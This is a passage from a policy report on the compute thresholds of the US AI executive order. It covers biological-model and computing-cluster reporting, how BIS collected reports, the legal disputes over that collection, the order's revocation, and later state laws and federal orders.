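Compute is a much weaker guide to risk when the models do different things. Halstead expected the link between compute and risk to be less reliable for biological tools than for chatbots, because the tools vary so much. Epoch AI took a similar view in its 2026 report, and added that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. These are expert judgements, since nobody has published a study measuring how risk varies with compute across many biological models.

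A model's training data can affect its risk more than how long it trained. Arc left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of Evo 2's training data, and EvolutionaryScale did the same for the open version of ESM3. These exclusions were meant to make the models less dangerous, but they do not reduce the operation count. Viral proteins make up only about 2% of the 252 million entries in UniProtKB, or roughly 1 billion tokens. A 10-billion-parameter model would have to train on them more than 1,600 times to reach 10^23 operations, so a model that specialised in viral proteins would almost never meet the threshold.

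The threshold would also have applied mainly to developers who were already fairly careful. Only 1.4% of the biology-specific models in Epoch AI's 2026 database have any documented safeguards, but Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards more often among the most capable models. Arc reported a risk assessment and tests for dangerous abilities before it released Evo 2. The government would have learned less about the hundreds of smaller models whose developers had done neither.

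Researchers still disagree about whether even the largest biological models are dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. They based this on the open 1.4-billion-parameter version, but mistakenly assigned it the largest version's compute. If their judgement is right, a model that was probably well below the US threshold could already add to the risk. They acknowledge that their judgement is subjective, and cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who found that current tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

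*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the engineering-biology research consortium EBRC, also expressed fairly little concern about current tools. It concluded that restricting these tools to approved users was probably not the right approach, partly because academic developers could not afford to run such a system. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) favoured mandatory oversight only for a narrow set of advanced models. It proposed starting with very large training runs and gave 10^26 operations as an example, which is 45 times Evo 2's total. No known biology-specific model would have met that criterion.

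The risk from a biological tool also depends on who can use it. RAND notes that these tools usually require specialist knowledge, and that AI agents built on language models may reduce this requirement. It evaluated how well seven such agents chose suitable biological tools, and studied how they used ESM3 and EVEscape, a tool that predicts how viruses might mutate to evade immunity. If agents become good at choosing and using these tools, an existing tool could become riskier without any change in its training compute.

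## The computing-cluster threshold

The cluster threshold applied to machines, unlike the two thresholds for models, which applied to training. Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report it, even if nobody had yet trained a model on it.

### Why the government wanted to know about hardware

BIS gave the official reason in its 2024 Federal Register proposal, arguing that US military suppliers would need dual-use foundation models to remain internationally competitive. To judge whether to encourage more development, it said, the government needed to know how many US companies were building such models, planned to build them or had the hardware to do so.

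Officials could also have used hardware reports as a check on developers. A large cluster is much harder to hide than a training run, because it takes months to build and is visible in satellite images. It also costs far more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the first 100,000 H100s of xAI's Memphis cluster at $5.3 billion, whereas the chip time for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. If a company had reported a cluster of that size but no training, officials could have asked what the cluster was for.

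However, the owner of a cluster is often not its main user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not necessarily show who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that much of Anthropic's computing power is on an Amazon campus in Indiana. Amazon possesses that cluster, so Amazon would have had to report it.

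The order is less clear about what a customer had to do if it rented an entire cluster. In May 2026, long after the order ended, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which belongs to xAI's parent company, SpaceX. A deal like this might have counted as acquiring a cluster, but the order did not define "acquire".

### What the definition covers

The order sets three conditions for a cluster, all of which leave room for interpretation. The machines must be in a single data center, be connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

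The order does not define where one data center ends and another begins. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings could count them as one cluster or two. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) treats a continuous campus as one site, and Epoch AI's separate database of data centers generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart. Either approach would group the two buildings, but the company could have argued that each was a separate data center.

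The machines also have to be "transitively connected", meaning that indirect links count. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same set even though A and C have no direct link. If only direct links counted, almost no large cluster would qualify, because large clusters don't link every machine directly to every other.

The order also does not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applies to each chip, server or cable. This makes no difference for the largest clusters. xAI's *Our gigafactory* gives Colossus's network bandwidth as 2.8 Tbit/s per server, 28 times the required speed. With eight chips per server, the usual number for H100s, each chip would have 350 Gbit/s.

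The last condition uses a theoretical maximum, so a cluster's actual workload doesn't matter. A cluster that is idle or divided among a dozen customers has the same maximum as one training a single model.

### How many chips it takes

The number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on which of the chip's rated speeds applies. Besides the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, NVIDIA advertises a speed twice the 8-bit figure that relies on a feature called sparsity. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Developers rarely get this speedup when training large models.

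| Rated speed used | Operations per second per H100 | H100s needed | Days to do 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 × 10^12 | About 101,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 × 10^12 | About 50,500 | 58 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 × 10^12 | About 25,300 | 116 |

The order's wording supports conflicting ways of measuring a cluster's speed. "Theoretical maximum" and "integer or floating-point operations" suggest using the highest number on the data sheet, which would include sparsity. But the maximum has to be "for training AI", which favours a speed developers could use in training. That would rule out sparsity and probably allow 8-bit arithmetic, though 16-bit was more common when Biden signed the order.

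The last column of the table shows how long a cluster would take to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster that just qualifies on its 16-bit rating takes about a month. One that just qualifies, and only on its 8-bit rating, takes 58 days if its owner trains in 16-bit arithmetic. Even a cluster of 25,300 H100s could pass the threshold in under four months, which is a normal length for a large training run.

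Smaller clusters could also have trained a model past 10^26 operations, but more slowly. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B could have done so in about six months, yet it was below the cluster threshold under every interpretation. The threshold was even less useful for finding developers of biological models. Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on 2,000 H100s, about 2% of the number needed to reach the threshold at 16-bit precision. A cluster at the threshold could pass 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation.

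Newer chips reduce the number needed. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 B300s would reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and 20,000 in 8-bit. If 4-bit speeds also counted, the number would fall further.

### What BIS proposed to change

BIS kept the figure of 10^20 in its September 2024 proposal but changed most of the conditions around it.

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's 2024 proposal |
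|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data center | Not mentioned |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Number format | Not specified | Not specified |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster |

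Excluding sparsity ruled out the lowest interpretation of the threshold, about 25,000 H100s. The proposal still didn't specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 H100s could not have been sure whether it had to report. If BIS had counted a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two, reaching the threshold at 16-bit precision would have taken about 202,000 H100s.

The change from "possess" to "coming into possession" could have mattered for existing clusters. Read literally, the new wording would not cover a company that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect, because the company would no longer be acquiring, developing or coming into possession of it. BIS probably didn't intend this, since the rule's introduction says that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information.

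The proposal covered the foreign branches of US companies, but Steptoe, a law firm, noted that it did not mention subsidiaries, which suggested they were not covered. If so, a US company could have avoided reporting a cluster abroad by having a foreign subsidiary own it.

### Training spread over several sites

Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s at each of two sites 50 km apart and trains one model on all of them. In 16-bit arithmetic, each site has a peak of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and together they have about 1.2 × 10^20. The order would not cover this hardware, because neither site alone reaches the threshold of 10^20. The proposal might cover it, since BIS had dropped the location condition. In 8-bit arithmetic, each site would exceed the threshold by itself.

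OpenAI similarly trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Epoch AI's highest estimate for that run, 100,000 H100s, is about 1% short of the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, so neither the order nor the proposal would have applied. In 8-bit arithmetic, the proposal could have applied if the clusters totaled more than 50,500 chips, but the order would have applied only if a single site had that many.

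Whether the proposal extended to several sites depends on the words "data center". BIS's introduction refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the text of the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking". A company could have argued that a cable between two cities was not data center networking. BIS could have replied that it had deliberately removed the words "single datacenter", and that removing them would have little effect if links between sites did not count.

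BIS's reading would have caused a different problem because it counted indirect links. Suppose a cloud company has 20 data centers, each with 6,000 H100s, and connects them with fast cables. On paper, it would have a cluster of 120,000 chips, even if it had never trained a model across two sites. The 300 Gbit/s condition would not necessarily have excluded this network. A 300 Gbit/s cable shared by 6,000 chips provides only 50 Mbit/s per chip, about a seven-thousandth of what each chip has inside Colossus.

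Sites joined by a slow connection can still train a model together. Sending one full set of 16-bit updates for a model with a trillion parameters over a 300 Gbit/s cable would take about 53 seconds. That would badly delay a run whose sites had to exchange updates every few seconds, but would matter much less if they exchanged them every hour. A better rule might have depended on whether the owner had used the sites for a single training run, or planned to.

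### Clusters that only run models

Neither version exempts clusters used only to run finished models for customers. Both refer to a cluster's maximum speed "for training AI" or "for AI training", which most naturally describes what the hardware can do. An owner could argue that machines reserved for customers are not for training. But H100s can both train and run models, so an exemption based on current use would let a company avoid reporting until it started training.

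The case for exemption is stronger for a cluster of chips designed only to run models. If the chips cannot train a model, or can train one only very slowly, the cluster's maximum training speed is below 10^20, however fast it is at other work.

Exempting hardware used to run models would have left out a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing power that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. The serving half would then be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times the 16-bit requirement, though spread over many sites.

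### The first clusters above the threshold

Epoch AI's dated list of large AI data centers makes it possible to estimate when the first ones crossed the thresholds. Epoch converts each site's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, into an equivalent number of H100s. The 8-bit threshold is therefore about 50,500 H100-equivalents, and the 16-bit threshold is about 101,000, assuming a site's chips, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

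The table below gives the first date on which Epoch AI puts a site of each company above each line.

| Owner | Above the 8-bit line | Above the 16-bit line |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Papillion, 11 August 2024 (80,000) | New Albany, 1 June 2025 (110,000) |
| xAI | Colossus 1, 2 September 2024 (100,000) | Colossus 1, 17 February 2025 (200,000) |
| Microsoft | Goodyear, 16 January 2025 (58,000) | Project Osmium, 1 March 2025 (150,000) |
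| Amazon | New Carlisle, 23 June 2025 (300,000) | New Carlisle, 23 June 2025 (300,000) |
| Oracle, for OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, 26 September 2025 (130,000) | Stargate Abilene, 26 September 2025 (130,000) |
| Meta | Prometheus, 14 October 2025 (92,000) | Temple, 9 December 2025 (170,000) |

Some of these companies may have crossed the threshold earlier, because Epoch AI's data focus on sites that opened in 2024 or later and omit some sites. The dates for Meta are especially doubtful, because the company was already training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s and could have built a much larger cluster at a site missing from the list. For most sites, Epoch AI expects its size estimate to be within a factor of 1.5, and its date within six months, 80% of the time.

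On the 8-bit reading, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, is the earliest known to cross the threshold. It would remain above the threshold even if Epoch AI's estimate were 1.5 times too high. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites begins in August 2024, so Google may have crossed before then. With sparsity included, the threshold is much lower, at 25,300 H100s. Several companies could have passed it before the record begins, so the same data cannot date the first crossing.

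Colossus, on which xAI trained Grok 3, is the earliest known candidate on the 16-bit reading. Its initial 100,000 H100s had a combined peak speed of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, which left it about 1,100 chips short of the threshold. Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reported in late September 2024 that all 100,000 were online at once. Experts had questioned whether xAI had enough electricity or the technical ability to run them together. A lack of electricity might not matter under a rule based on theoretical capacity, but the chips would still have to share a network to count as one cluster.

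xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. If it finished on 17 February 2025, the date Epoch AI gives, it would have started around 17 November 2024. Adding chips at a steady pace, it would have crossed the 16-bit threshold within about two days of starting, two months before Trump revoked the order. If it connected them all at the end, it would have crossed four weeks after the revocation. A crossing in late 2024 seems more likely, because companies usually bring chips into use in stages.

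Epoch AI's list has six sites above the 8-bit threshold by 20 January 2025 and none above the 16-bit threshold. The six are three Google sites, Colossus, Microsoft's Goodyear site and a data center in Virginia whose chips have no listed owner. The choice of format also affects how many companies BIS should have found above the thresholds in September 2024, when it estimated between zero and 15. Two companies on the list were above the 8-bit threshold at that point, and none was above the 16-bit one.

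Under the 16-bit reading, the threshold would also not have covered hardware used to train the two models that probably passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. OpenAI spread its chips for GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and xAI appears to have started training Grok 3 when Colossus was still just below the threshold. Both companies would have had to report the models, but not necessarily the clusters.

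### How many exist in 2026

On 11 June 2026, about 25 sites on Epoch AI's list were above the 16-bit threshold and about 34 were above the 8-bit one. Two of the 25 were outside the United States: DayOne's site in Johor, Malaysia, and Alibaba's in Zhangbei, China. The order might not have applied to either.

The count of 25 depends on the accuracy of Epoch AI's size estimates. It would fall to 18 if Epoch AI had overestimated the size of every site by a factor of 1.5, and rise to 30 if it had underestimated every site by the same factor.

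More sites have crossed the threshold since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that Meta's site in Los Lunas grew from 100,000 to 134,000 H100-equivalents in late October, and its site in Aiken from 78,000 to 147,000 in early November. Four other sites on the June list were due to pass 101,000 by mid-August. If they all opened on time, the total would have reached about 31 sites by early November. Two of Huawei's sites in China, at 81,000 and 53,000, were above the 8-bit line but below the 16-bit line.

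The count on the 8-bit reading is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) aims to include sites whose computing hardware will need at least roughly 100 megawatts once complete, with a lower minimum outside the United States. At the efficiency of Meta's Aiken site, a cluster of 50,500 H100-equivalents needs only about 44 megawatts, so a company could build one that Epoch AI would not try to track. Very large sites are much less likely to be missing.

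There is also an error in the other direction, because these figures are for sites and the order applied to clusters. Epoch AI points out that the buildings at a site may not share a network. An owner with 150,000 H100-equivalents in two separate networks of 75,000 would have no cluster above the 16-bit threshold but two above the 8-bit one.

The largest sites are now far above the threshold in either number format. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites. The largest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 15 times the 16-bit requirement and 29 times the 8-bit one. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site could do 10^26 operations in about two days. The next four, which belong to Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, each had at least seven times the 16-bit requirement.

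### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

A developer outside the United States could train a model on a US company's machines without having to report it under the rules BIS proposed for US persons. The cluster's owner would report the hardware but not who was using it. Section 4.2(c) of the order was meant to close this gap. It gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

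Each report had to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign companies that resold US cloud services would have to report their own foreign customers' runs to the US cloud company, which would pass the information to Commerce and bar any reseller that did not provide these reports from selling its services. The order based this section on emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, rather than on the Defense Production Act.

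Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule for foreign customers covered a model only if it required more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the order's definition. This rule was narrower than the duties on US developers and cluster owners, which each used one of these thresholds.

Suppose a foreign company rents a cluster of 40,000 H100s and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, this takes about 146 days. The model is at twice the general threshold, but the cluster is below the cluster threshold in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so the cloud company would not have to report the model unless sparsity counts. A US company that trained the same model on the same cluster would have to report it.

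By contrast, a customer that rented 40,000 chips inside a connected cluster of 120,000 would be covered, because the condition applies to the whole cluster and not just the customer's share. The cloud company would therefore have to know how its network was connected as well as what the customer had rented. It would also have to find out or estimate how many operations the training required.

The lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, did not apply under this section of the order. A foreign laboratory could therefore have trained a protein model with 10^24 operations on a US cloud without triggering a report. That is consistent with the section's purpose of preventing cyberattacks.

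BIS proposed a rule in January 2024 that combined this reporting with a requirement that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order a year later. The identity checks had a separate basis in Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021, but the instruction to report foreign customers' AI training came from Biden's order.

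## How Commerce collected reports and how the order was revoked

BIS is known to have collected reports under the order only once, through a survey it sent to AI developers on 26 January 2024. It proposed a quarterly reporting rule that September but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The January 2024 survey

The survey went out two days before the order's deadline. According to BIS's later proposal in the Federal Register, the survey was mandatory and went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had just announced the plan at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note from the same day by the law firm Akin, reports her saying that the administration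 was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to learn about models trained with a lot of computing power. Companies already had the questions by 29 January, when *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration would start implementing the requirement.

Wilfully refusing to answer such a survey is a crime under the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

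Officials said very little about the answers. The fullest public account is a sentence in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It states that developers of the most powerful systems had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they had for such training. The department did not name the developers, say how many there were, or reveal whether any planned model exceeded 10^26 operations. Its statement also seems slightly at odds with BIS's estimate, published seven weeks earlier, that as few as zero companies exceeded the thresholds. Both could be true if the reported clusters were slightly below the threshold.

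The questions are not public either, but later complaints from SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, give some idea of them. Its *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) suggests that BIS asked for scores on general benchmarks, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and details of when a company would pause development or deployment. BIS also seems to have asked whether outside evaluators had judged a model suitable for release. SIIA replied that evaluators are not usually in a position to decide that. It also wanted room for longer explanations, so some questions probably offered only fixed answers.

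This secrecy was normal for BIS. At a July 2024 hearing, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of the proposal, described the bureau's surveys under the Act as "highly confidential and bespoke" and said they informed export controls and other agencies' national security work (printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026). The Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm national defense. The AI survey may therefore have influenced policy without any public record of it.

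### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Republicans attacked the legal basis of the reporting requirement before BIS had received any answers. Senator Mike Rounds told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024).

BIS set out the government's case most fully in its September proposal, which relied on section 705 of the Act. That section lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and it specifically includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. President Barack Obama delegated this power to Commerce in 2012, and BIS regularly used it to survey other industries.

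BIS then had to connect AI models to defense. It pointed out that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, and argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these. It gave four reasons for wanting information:

- The government needed to know whether it should stimulate the development of more models.
- It needed test results to judge whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could injure or kill people.
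- It needed to know how well companies protected their models, since an attacker might disable or manipulate them.
- It had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the most detailed case against the government at a House hearing in March 2024. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), he argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase defense production, that a president cannot use it to make law in place of Congress, and that it is an emergency power and there was no emergency.

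Chilson's point about emergencies is his weakest. The passage of section 705 that BIS quoted does not require an emergency, and a Defense Department official told the Senate Banking Committee that her department used the Act every day. His constitutional argument mostly depends on his argument about production. If section 705 covers the reports, Congress had already given the President the power to demand them, even though it was still considering dozens of AI bills.

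The objection about production is more serious. Chilson accepted that section 705 was the most relevant part of the Act, but said the government usually studied an industry to decide where to spend money expanding it. US companies were already building large models as fast as they could, so BIS's suggestion that it might need to stimulate production was not very convincing. Questions about whether a model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon look more like safety regulation. Twenty state attorneys general made a similar argument in a letter to Raimondo. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, cited the letter when she called this use of the Act illegal. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, added that earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages of physical goods.

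Some critics exaggerated the reporting duty. At the House Oversight Committee hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Mace said that developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering developing new AI systems", but the 10^26 threshold excluded almost all developers.

Representative Jay Obernolte put the legal objection to Raimondo in June, saying that the companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) quotes her reply that modern defense depends on AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as well as "tanks and missiles". Her reply explains why AI matters to defense, but not why the Act covers safety tests on commercial models. The foundation opposed the reporting requirement and may have picked an unflattering part of her testimony.

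The government probably had a stronger legal case for the survey than for the proposed rule that followed. A single set of questions to an important industry is close to what section 705 describes, whereas quarterly reports with no end date look more like permanent regulation. Lawfare, a legal publication, later wrote about the Act and AI that "different demands raise very different legal questions". No court seems to have ruled on the survey or the proposed rule before the revocation made the dispute largely moot.

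### The proposed quarterly reports

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release, describes the January survey as a "pilot". The new system would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a covered activity or planned one in the next six months. The covered activities were training runs above 10^26 operations and acquiring or developing a large cluster.
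2. BIS would send the company questions, which it had to answer within 30 days.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it after BIS pointed this out.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, but could ask for more time.
5. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

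For example, a company that gave its only notice on 15 April 2025 would have sent its last confirmation 21 months later, on 15 January 2027. A new training run above the threshold would have restarted the count. Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have had to report only later changes.

The six-month horizon would have given the government useful warning. OpenAI likely began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, and xAI probably began training Grok 3 around late September. If the rule had been in force and the companies had made their plans early enough, OpenAI would have had to notify BIS of its run by 15 January and xAI by 15 April. BIS could then have asked, before training started, how each company meant to protect its model. If the companies had planned the runs three months later, their next notices would still have come before training began.

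BIS had only the January survey. OpenAI may have described its plans for GPT-4.5 in its answers, if BIS sent it the questions. xAI was then about eight months from starting to train Grok 3, and there is no public evidence that BIS asked xAI about the model then or later.

### Comments on the proposal

Trade associations mostly wanted fewer reports. BIS had estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Both SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided this by 15, the highest number of companies BIS thought might exceed the thresholds, to get about 333 hours per company. They said this was too low because a report would need work from engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast demand for computing. Dividing by the highest number of companies gives the minimum hours per company, though the Chamber called it the maximum BIS expected.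 If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

Even if BIS's figure was ten times too low and each company spent 3,330 hours a year on reporting, the cost would have been small. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would have been about $670,000, or roughly 0.5% of the $140 million in chip time needed for a run of 10^26 operations. Few start-ups, which SIIA was particularly worried about, could have afforded to cross the threshold.

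The Chamber asked for annual reports, and SIIA for reports once or twice a year. Annual reports would have weakened the rule considerably unless BIS had also required companies to disclose plans more than six months ahead. A company reporting each January would have had to disclose its plans only up to July. If it decided in August to train a model from September to December, BIS would not have heard about the run until it was over.

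The associations had better arguments about practical details. Both asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, which the proposal did not make clear. They also worried about leaks. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" but proposed to receive notices by email. SIIA warned against emailing encrypted files and then sending the password in a separate email, since anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. Mace had raised a similar concern in March, citing a researcher's warning that the reports could become a "target list" for foreign hackers.

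Other groups rejected the rule or its main criterion. Americans for Prosperity's foundation asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, according to the group's *Defense Production Act* page. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing power to decide who had to report.

Organisations concerned with AI risk wanted BIS to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for fuller reporting of red-team results, a registry of chips, and a confidential channel through which employees could contact the government (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a similar channel that outside parties could also use. These channels would have helped BIS discover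 runs that companies failed to report, which it had no other obvious way to do. MIRI supported the rule partly because the information could help the government "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". The proposal did not give BIS that power, but the rule's opponents feared this kind of gatekeeping.

### The revocation

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14148 gives general reasons about diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy. It gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order and does not mention the reporting thresholds.

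Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179. It described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation, called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and set a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A White House fact sheet called the requirements of Biden's order unnecessarily burdensome. Accounts of the revocation sometimes confuse Trump's two orders. The Daily Signal's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, for example, credits Executive Order 14179 with revoking Biden's order, but Trump's earlier order had already done so.

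Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Executive Order 14179 therefore directed officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew its proposed rule, but this made no difference to companies, because a proposed rule has no legal force until an agency finalizes it.

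### What companies still owed the government

After 20 January 2025, the order no longer required a company training a model above 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the run, its security measures or its test results. This was true even if most of the training had taken place while the order was in force. xAI could therefore release Grok 3 that February without having to notify BIS, and OpenAI could do the same with GPT-4.5.

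A company that had never answered the January 2024 survey could arguably still have owed BIS a reply after the revocation, because the penalties for ignoring the survey came from the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not change. However, the new administration had little reason to pursue such a company.

BIS also kept its general power to survey industry, so it could have sent AI developers new questions without Biden's order, though there is no public sign that it did. Kendler had told senators that the relevant parts of the Act would expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, and Lawfare reports that Congress extended them through September 2026.

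Some companies continued to share information voluntarily. Two leading developers had agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, examine their major models before release. These agreements did not depend on the order's thresholds.

### State laws that reused the number

California and New York have since written the threshold of 10^26 operations into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses almost the same wording as the order, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

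The order left open whether computation after the original training run counts toward the threshold. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, so it clearly covers a model that passes 10^26 operations only during post-training.

The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and give the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But California does not require developers to notify the state before training a model, even one well past the threshold. Such a notice is the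 first information BIS would have received.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million threshold for a developer's spending on computing. The amended version keeps 10^26 but, like California's law, uses $500 million in annual revenue to identify large developers. These developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

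Both laws could face federal opposition. The Daily Signal reports that Trump later ordered Commerce to identify state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and created a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Congress has not replaced the federal reporting duty. Several bills on frontier AI were pending in December 2026, but it is unclear whether any would use an operation count.

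### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order sets up a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", which the government identifies through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. It does not use a compute threshold.

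| Measure | How a model qualifies | Compulsory | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Yes | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | From January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber ability | No | From June 2026 |

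The new approach can cover a model that is good at hacking even if it took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It could also miss a much larger model whose main danger lies in biology. The government can apply it only once a model is at least partly trained.

This arrangement is also much harder for outsiders to follow. Researchers could use Grok 3's chips and training time to estimate whether it had passed 10^26 operations, but they cannot repeat a classified test. On 1 September 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued several agencies, including BIS, for records about the arrangement. In a motion filed with the lawsuit, Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that news reports from August confirmed that officials had finalized the framework in secret.

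## Whether a fixed compute threshold picks out the models that matter

The case for the general threshold rests on four premises:

1. More training compute makes a model more capable.
2. A more capable model poses more risk to national security.
3. A fixed threshold stays close enough to the most advanced models to be useful for some years.
4. The number of models above it stays small enough for the government to handle.

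Biden's order did not spell out why a fixed compute threshold would pick out the models that matter, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts them into three groups. Some favour compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and some would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

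Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* is the most detailed defence of compute thresholds. In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

### Compute and capability

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, experimentally observed patterns in which a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower loss usually do better on practical tasks too. A developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold, while keeping the same design and training method, therefore gets a weaker model.

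Hooker objects to a fixed threshold because designs and methods keep changing. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

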